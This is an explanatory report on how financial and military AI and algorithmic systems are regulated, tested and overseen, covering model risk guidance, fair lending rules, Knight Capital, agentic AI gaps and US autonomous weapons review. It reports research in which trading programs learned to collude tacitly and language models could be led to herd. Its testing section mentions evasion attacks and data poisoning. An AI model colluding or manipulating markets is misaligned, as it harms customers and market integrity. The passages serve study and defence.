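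The PRA's SS1/23 sets out five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways of reducing the remaining risk. Most of this would be familiar to an American validator, with two notable exceptions. The 2011 US guidance defined a model as having quantitative output, while SS1/23 also includes qualitative output, so a program that sorts customers' complaints into categories is easier to bring under the British principles. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk management, and British law can hold senior managers personally to account for failures in their area.

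SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, so it sets out what the PRA expects and does not itself create legal duties. But the PRA's binding rules require banks to manage their risks effectively. If a bank ignored SS1/23 and its loan model failed, the PRA could treat this as evidence that the bank had broken those rules and fine it or restrict its business.

### Reasons for a rejected applicant

Model risk management mainly protects the bank. The 2011 guidance described the possible harm from a bad model as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. A bank sees the defaults when its loan model wrongly approves people, but it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid, and each of those mistakes loses it only a little profit. Those applicants have to rely on lending law for protection.

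Under Regulation B, a lender must notify a rejected applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The CFPB's official interpretation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

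The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived at their address long enough. The notice can help applicants find errors in their records, but they may not learn from it what they would need to change to get a loan.

It can also be hard to say which factor was the main reason for a refusal. A lender may compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the applicant got 30 points for payment history and 25 for how much of their available credit they were using. People who only just passed averaged 50 and 35, so payment history looks like the main reason because the gap is larger. All applicants averaged 52 and 50, which makes credit use look like the main reason instead. The choice of method can matter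 even more for a machine-learning model, because the effect of one item can depend on many others.

In 2022, the CFPB published a circular stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circular only explained the duty, which remains in Regulation B.

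### Fair lending after the 2026 rule

Even when the reasons given for a model's decisions are accurate, the model may reject one group much more often than another. Suppose the loan model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A (60%) and 180 of 400 from group B (45%). Group B's approval rate is 75% of group A's, and under a rule of thumb from US employment law, anything below 80% is a warning sign. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 21 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

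The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debt. The bank needs to find out which inputs cause the gap. Suppose the model gives points for five years of unbroken employment. If removing this item raises group B's approval rate to 54% and barely changes the model's accuracy, the bank could drop it.

Until recently, US regulation gave the bank a strong legal reason to do so. Under the "effects test", which lawyers call disparate impact, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group disproportionately and the lender could not justify it. The CFPB removed the test from Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. A lender using a neutral factor breaks the revised rule only if it uses the factor as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected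 group. The bank could therefore keep the employment item under Regulation B, even after finding out how it affects group B.

Before the change, the CFPB had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in its supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Disparate-impact claims remain possible under other laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows them. Leung (2026) reports that California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognise disparate impact under state law. A national lender may therefore have to keep testing for disparate impact, at least in some states and for some products.

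Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

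The CFPB mainly argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no language about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. Opponents read the text differently, and they also point to a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

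The CFPB also worries that liability for effects encourages lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, and discourages innovation. The first concern is partly valid, since a lender cannot test for a gap between groups without estimating which group each person belongs to. But a test of intent is a weak check on machine learning, because a model can learn a combination of inputs that closely tracks race without anyone intending or noticing it.

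### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A faulty trading program can lose money in minutes, while a bad credit model usually takes months. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule. The rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that stop an order before it goes out if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

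Knight Capital, one of the largest US brokers, handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million after an error on 1 August 2012. The software that caused the loss followed fixed instructions and did not use machine learning.

Knight's order router split large customer orders into small ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, but did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

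When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion more.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but it had not been designed to send alerts this way

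Staff generally did not read such messages. Once trading had started, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found that several basic controls were missing:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- It had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders.
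- Its main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits.
- It had no written procedure for installing code on the router, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

A limit on the size of each order would not have helped much, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight needed a limit on the total. The firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

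The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. In their review, they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it had fixed only that problem.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule.

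### Europe's more detailed trading rules

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading have applied since January 2018 and specify many of the controls that the SEC's rule leaves to the firm. The EU rules consist of a directive on financial markets, MiFID II, and a more detailed regulation from 2017.

| Control | SEC market access rule | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before trading | Credit and capital limits; blocks on apparent errors | Limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages |
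| Testing | No specific test, but the SEC faulted Knight's controls on new code | Tests before first use and before any substantial update, away from the live market |
| Halting | No named "kill switch", but the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to stop its router | The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately |
| Review | Annual review and certification by the chief executive | Annual self-assessment and validation report |

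The EU rules also require firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy before it shuts down and waits for a person to restart it. This would have suited Knight's problem well, because Power Peg kept repeating the same instruction. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate, the unwanted positions would have reached about $12 million in five seconds, compared with more than $6 billion after 45 minutes.

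## Where is oversight of financial AI thin?

In American banks, oversight is thinnest for generative and agentic AI, because the federal guidance on models excludes both. Oversight is also thin everywhere for failures that affect many firms at once, since validators and examiners mostly look at one firm at a time. British regulators apply general rules to all AI, and Singapore has proposed more specific guidelines.

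Agentic AI carries out a series of actions with little human direction. For example, a bank might use an agent that investigates a disputed card payment, decides whether the customer is right and refunds the money.

### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and OCC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with new guidance issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The new text still recommends validation, monitoring and effective challenge. However, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies removed the annual review, the explicit duties for boards and much of the detailed advice on validation. A bank can now decide how often to re-examine its loan model. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring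 models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores a loan application, but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends refusing it. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. Knight Capital's order router worked this way, so similar software at a bank would probably fall outside the guidance.

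The agencies wrote that a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic AI remain subject to the general expectations for banks. But those expectations don't specify how a bank should validate a language model that may give two different answers to the same question.

#### No criticism for non-compliance

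The agencies also stated that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This changes the law less than it seems, because regulations they adopted in 2021 already bar examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. But banks had treated the 2011 guidance as close to compulsory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it counted as a rule under the law on congressional review of regulations, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

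The agencies gave supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as their reasons for the revision. They wanted each bank to match its controls to its own risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, has argued that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance for allowing responsible innovation. Its members had difficulty with the old text, which regulators wrote for statistical models that, unlike chatbots, give the same output each time.

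The American Banker article accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It warns especially about agents that pass work to each other. For example, one agent might read a loan applicant's documents, a second check for fraud, a third set the terms, a fourth write the contract and a fifth send the money. If each is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the bank would mishandle nearly one loan in ten, even though every agent could pass a test that allows 3% errors.

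### What banks use

In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, surveyed firms on their use of AI. Three-quarters already used it. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, accounted for 17% of uses. Just over half of all uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it.

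These figures predate most of today's agents, so the fully autonomous share may be much higher now. A 2026 Deloitte survey cited by American Banker found that nearly three-quarters of companies across all industries plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% have a mature way of governing them. Plans are weak evidence of what companies will do, and banks may be more cautious than the average company.

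In June 2026, American regulators were questioning banks about AI, in writing and in conversation, but were not yet prescribing what banks should do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used agents in cyber defence and could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). In the same article, an executive at a large European bank said that AI might do major damage to banks and markets within six months.

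### What examiners can still do

A footnote to the April guidance preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An unsafe or unsound practice can lead to an order to stop, a fine or, in the worst case, the loss of deposit insurance.

However, the OCC and FDIC narrowed this power four months later. Under a rule they issued on 27 August, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has caused material financial harm to the bank or is likely to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable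 standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

The rule also limits when examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct a problem. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out the resulting options, which the table simplifies.

| Examiner's response | When the OCC or FDIC can use it | Effect on the bank |
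|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | For weaknesses that do not justify a formal finding | Management decides whether to act |
| Matter requiring attention | For an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or already has, or for a breach of banking law | The bank has to correct the problem |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | For an imprudent practice that is likely to cause material financial harm, or already has | The bank faces an order or a penalty |

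Suppose a bank that earns $2 billion a year lets an agent refund disputed payments without testing whether customers can trick it, and fraudsters obtain $3 million. The loss is 0.15% of a year's earnings, so an examiner could probably make only an observation, unless the bank had also broken a law. If the agent instead wrongly refused $3 million of honest claims, the bank would gain money at its customers' expense, and an examiner would need to find a breach of consumer law.

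In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC acknowledged a similar problem with individual bankers. They had planned to apply the new definition to people as well as banks, but one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank. A banker could have made bad loans at a large bank without consequence and then done the same at a smaller one, so the agencies dropped the plan. A single AI agent at a large bank may also do too little damage to meet the definition, but the agencies made no exception for AI agents. The rule does lower the threshold for material harm at banks whose size, complexity or activities make them riskier, which may help somewhat.

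Critics of the rule also worried about improbable but severe disasters. If an agent that moves a bank's own cash had a 1% chance each year of losing $5 billion, that loss would be very serious but not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The agencies declined to define "likely" as a percentage, and wrote only that the harm must be more than speculative or merely possible. An examiner might still be able to issue a matter requiring attention, which requires a lower likelihood of harm.

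It may also be hard to show that a bank departed from generally accepted standards when an AI system is new. Some commenters asked the agencies to clarify how the test applies to novel activities, but the agencies left this to examiners' judgement. An examiner can point to decades of common practice for credit models. There is much less agreement on how to test an agent that handles refunds, and the April guidance does not help to establish any.

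In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap new limits on bank examiners' criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have also asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried about the lack of AI rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely.

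### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued the April guidance, they said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the request was still planned in July. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, does not list it, so the agencies have apparently not published the request or publicly settled the questions it would cover.

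Private conversations with banks are a poor substitute for a public request for information. Consumer groups, researchers and rejected borrowers could respond to a public one, and outsiders could compare the banks' answers with other evidence.

The OCC has meanwhile given its own examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it issued on 4 November. The OCC (2026), like the FDA, now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. The framework has 16 components, from permitted use to internal audit. For the refund agent, an examiner might ask:

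- which accounts the agent can reach, and how much it can refund;
- whether an employee approves each refund or only watches the agent and can stop it;
- how the bank would suspend the agent and handle claims without it;
- how the bank monitors rare errors that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is more sensible than the April guidance, which excludes both systems because of how they work.

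The OCC's framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Even if a bank has no way to suspend its refund agent, the examiner must meet the August rule's tests before requiring the bank to add one.

State regulators have published their own examination questions and risk tiers. They supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most of these banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the state questions may matter more to them than the federal guidance does.

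### When many firms make the same mistake

Even thorough validation at every bank can miss a danger to the financial system as a whole. Suppose each of 20 banks has a credit model with a 5% chance of failing badly in any year. If the models fail independently, five or more will fail badly in the same year about once every 390 years. If all 20 banks bought the same model and it fails everywhere at once, all of them will be affected about once every 20 years. The validators at each bank would see the same 5% risk in both cases.

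Trading models can also cause the conditions in which they fail. Suppose ten funds each hold $10 billion of the same bonds, and each fund's model sells a tenth of its holding when the price drops by 3%. One fund can sell $1 billion without much effect. If all ten sell on the same morning, the market has to absorb $10 billion, the price drops further and the models sell again. A back-test may not reveal this because it uses prices from years when the other funds had different models.

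In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It also warned that AI trading systems could act together in ways that make a shock worse.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models follow the crowd. They repeated an earlier experiment on human traders, using language models instead. Each trader receives a private but imperfect clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding.

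The language models relied more on their private clues than the human traders did, which suggests that AI advice could reduce some kinds of bubble. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told the models to maximise profit, they could be led to herd where herding was profitable. A bank's choice of instructions could therefore affect market stability as well as its own returns.

The experiment mainly concerns traders who copy each other. It provides less evidence about traders who make the same mistake separately because they use the same model, as the 20 banks do.

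*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs came to trade less aggressively against each other and made more than competitive profits, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. One cause was a shared flaw in how they learned. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program tended to abandon that strategy for good, so they all became too cautious. A validator who examined one program would find no instruction to collude. The study shows that this can happen, but the simulated market was much simpler than a real one, so the results don't establish how often it does.

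American bank supervision does little to address such risks. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommend that a bank consider what could go wrong in several models at once, including through shared data or assumptions, but only in its own models. When critics objected that the August rule neglected risks to the wider system, the OCC and FDIC replied that these were not the focus of these powers. They expect the system to benefit if each bank concentrates on its own largest financial risks. That would not help the 20 banks, because none of them can tell from its own records that the other 19 have bought the same model. A supervisor could find this out by comparing the banks' model inventories.

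### Britain's argument over existing rules

British regulators have chosen not to write special rules for AI in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it planned none because the technology changes quickly and its existing rules apply. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

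The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers need to understand about the systems they answer for. It also called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock and for the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision.

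The British position is stronger than the American one in an important respect, because the Consumer Duty is binding and protects customers even when the bank loses nothing. The FCA can therefore act if the refund agent wrongly rejects honest claims. The rule has a duty-holder, an authority and a penalty, but the committee's criticism is persuasive on a narrower point. A senior manager cannot easily tell in advance, from a duty to deliver good outcomes, how many wrong refusals are too many or what testing would be enough.

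The Bank of England responded that it had already taken steps to assess the risks from AI. A week after the committee's report, the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance in the long term. In these responses, neither body told firms what testing would satisfy the existing rules. Anand and colleagues report that by October the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the two central banks feared AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected. Better plans would help a bank restore services after an AI agent failed, but they would not show whether the agent was fit to use.

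### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Unlike the April guidance in the United States, the proposal covered generative AI and agents. It applied to all financial institutions, with controls in proportion to their size and use of AI, and gave them a year to adapt once the guidelines were final.

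Under the proposal, a bank would list its AI systems and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. The refund agent might get a high rating for reliance if it settled most claims without an employee, even if the average refund were only $40. The bank would then set controls for testing, fairness, human oversight, monitoring and changes to the system. Its board and senior managers would be responsible for making sure this happened.

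MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm does not face a fine just for departing from them. But MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk, and a poor assessment can bring closer supervision. A Singaporean bank that had never tested its refund agent could therefore draw MAS's attention before the agent lost any money.

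## How are military AI systems tested and approved?

Armed forces mostly test and approve their own AI. In the United States, senior officials at the Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) must approve some autonomous weapons twice. No outside regulator takes part, and the process mostly doesn't cover software that helps officers choose targets.

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which applies to the whole department. The department first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As an example, suppose the US Army wants a new loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead. The drone circles over an area for up to 40 minutes, searches for armoured vehicles with a camera and image-recognition software, and destroys one by diving into it.

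### Autonomous or semi-autonomous?

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find vehicles, point them out and steer the final dive, as long as a person chooses what to hit.

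The munition is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator watches its video and marks one particular tank. It is autonomous if the operator draws a six-kilometre square on a map and tells it to attack any tank of a certain model inside. Choosing the model does not make it semi-autonomous, because under the directive a type of target is not a specific group. The munition remains autonomous even if the operator can watch it and call off the attack.

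Homing weapons that find their target after launch are harder to classify. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if troops use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to detect only the selected targets when it switches on. A missile that arrives in 20 seconds could plausibly meet this condition, because a tank driving at 30 km/h moves about 170 metres in that time. If the munition takes ten minutes to arrive, the tank could be five kilometres away and a different vehicle could be in its place. The directive sets no limit on flight time or distance.

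Classification depends on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could run fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive partly addresses this by prohibiting commanders from using or modifying such weapons to operate autonomously without the necessary approval. But the Army could avoid the review at the outset by declaring that it does not intend to use the munition's autonomous mode.

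### Which weapons need senior review?

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, so a small change to a munition or its use can determine whether it needs that review.

| Version of the munition | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator marks one tank on the video | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It attacks any tank of a given model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| It can do either, and the Army plans to use both modes | Autonomous | Yes |
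| It intercepts drones attacking a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| It carries a jammer instead of a warhead and disrupts enemy radars | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |

The exemption for defending bases applies only when the weapon targets equipment and is protecting an occupied site from an urgent or massed attack. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The exemptions exist because nobody can approve 30 separate shots at 30 incoming missiles in time. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.

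### Two approvals and a waiver

If the Army wants the version that searches an area by itself, three officials must approve it before formal development. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. The weapon needs a second round of approval before troops receive it, this time from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment instead of the research official, along with the other two. A working group that includes lawyers and testing experts advises them.

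At the first review, the evidence is mostly about design and plans. The officials must verify, among other things, that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
- the munition will attack only within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator;
- the design and planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
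- the Army has plans for realistic tests, including possible enemy interference;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

By the second review, the Army must have tested how the munition performs under realistic conditions and demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off. The Army also needs a completed legal review and a system for detecting changes in the setting, data or use that could cause failures.

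The directive requires the tests to match the possible consequences of a mistaken attack, but it does not set a maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon. Even showing that the munition picks a wrong target less than once in 100 attacks would take about 300 trials without a mistake, so the Army would probably rely heavily on simulation and on flights without a warhead.

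Approval covers only the weapon that the officials reviewed. The Army needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Adding pickup trucks to the munition's targets would probably require a new review, because civilians drive them too, but retraining it on more pictures of the same tanks probably wouldn't. Whether a change requires review depends a lot on how the maker describes the original product, as it does under the FDA's change control plans, but the directive doesn't require the Army to list future changes in advance.

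Any of the four officials involved in these reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on the waiver. A waiver removes the senior review, but the weapon must still be tested, and lawyers must still examine it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has also legislated on notification of waivers.

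Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviews are. In 2019, seven years after the directive began, a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed senior review, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon has since been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons go through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon has good reason to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, because an enemy could exploit them, but it could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, refused or sent back without revealing anything about their design.

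### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, and neither did the earlier version, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. Many people believe that it does, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official saying in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

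A commander could make that judgment before launching the munition. She might have fresh reports that an enemy tank company is in the square and civilians have left, and limit the search to 30 minutes because the reports will soon be out of date. The munition could then destroy a tank that no person had seen. If a bus full of refugees drove into the square after ten minutes, their safety would depend on the software unless an operator was watching and had time to intervene.

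The flexible wording is useful because people have less time to make decisions when a ship is under missile attack than in a planned raid. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the phrase still lacked a clear definition in 2026. This is a serious weakness because two reviewers could disagree about whether the same munition complies, and nothing in the text would settle the disagreement.

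Human Rights Watch also points out that the 2023 version replaced "shall" with "will" in its requirements. A Pentagon official said this followed the department's style guide and was not meant to change anything.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Human approval can also add very little safety. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot was not a machine-learning system, but its computer classified the objects its radar detected, and its crews had very little time to question those classifications.

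The first case occurred in March, when a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the Tornado's flight path as that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's electronic identification system also failed to respond, probably because of a power fault.

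The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and followed their rules of engagement. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command found that the aircraft had been mistaken for a ballistic missile.

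In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's electronic identification system had worked poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, but no one had fixed it. The batteries also received too little information from other sensors. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

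The board estimated that the Patriot units, of which up to 60 were deployed, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each observation carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, two million observations would produce two on average. As with the sepsis alert, much of the problem was that real targets were rare. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

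A new system that did Patriot's job and had an operator able to stop it would apparently qualify for the directive's exemption for systems that defend bases. The senior officials would then not have to review it, so its safety would depend even more on the ordinary tests.

### Testing the munition under realistic conditions

The Pentagon's operational test office evaluates how weapons perform when troops use them. Its rules for AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. The manual requires testers to evaluate the AI model as part of the complete system. A model that works well on a developer's computer may do worse after engineers compress it to fit a munition's small processor.

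Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see. It has to represent real operations and include conditions that are new to the model. For the munition, it might include tanks under snow, burnt-out tanks and combine harvesters. The contract should give testers access to the training data and the model itself, because without these they can't tell how much the test differs from what the model was trained on.

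#### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system is expected to work. Testers must define this range, gather evidence across all of it, and look for circumstances that could push the system outside it. For the munition, the envelope would include weather, light and terrain, and should also include traffic.

Suppose the munition recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 50 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, it would identify 45 tanks correctly and mistake ten other vehicles for tanks, so 82% of its targets would be correct. If the area had only five tanks and the same number of other vehicles, only 31% would be correct. A commander who knew only the 82% figure might send the munition somewhere it would mostly attack civilians.

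#### Operators and enemies

The manual also covers human-machine teaming, or how well people and the system work together. Testers must find out whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its envelope, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers could, for example, make the munition choose a wrong vehicle without warning the operator. If the munition hits eight seconds after choosing a target and most operators need 12 seconds to notice and press the abort button, the button provides little protection.

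Tests must also include attacks on the AI. In an evasion attack, the enemy tries to fool the model, perhaps by fixing wooden panels to a tank to change its outline. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data used to train or test the model. The manual also requires testers to try to extract information from the model, which matters for a munition that might land in enemy territory without exploding.

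This kind of testing differs from most medical or financial testing because the enemy adapts to the system. An army that loses ten tanks to the munition will try new camouflage within days.

#### Retesting after updates

The Army therefore needs to update the munition often, and an update can introduce new faults. Under the manual, the Army's plan must state what will trigger new tests after the munition enters service. Testers must make it possible to detect data drift promptly, and must support ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

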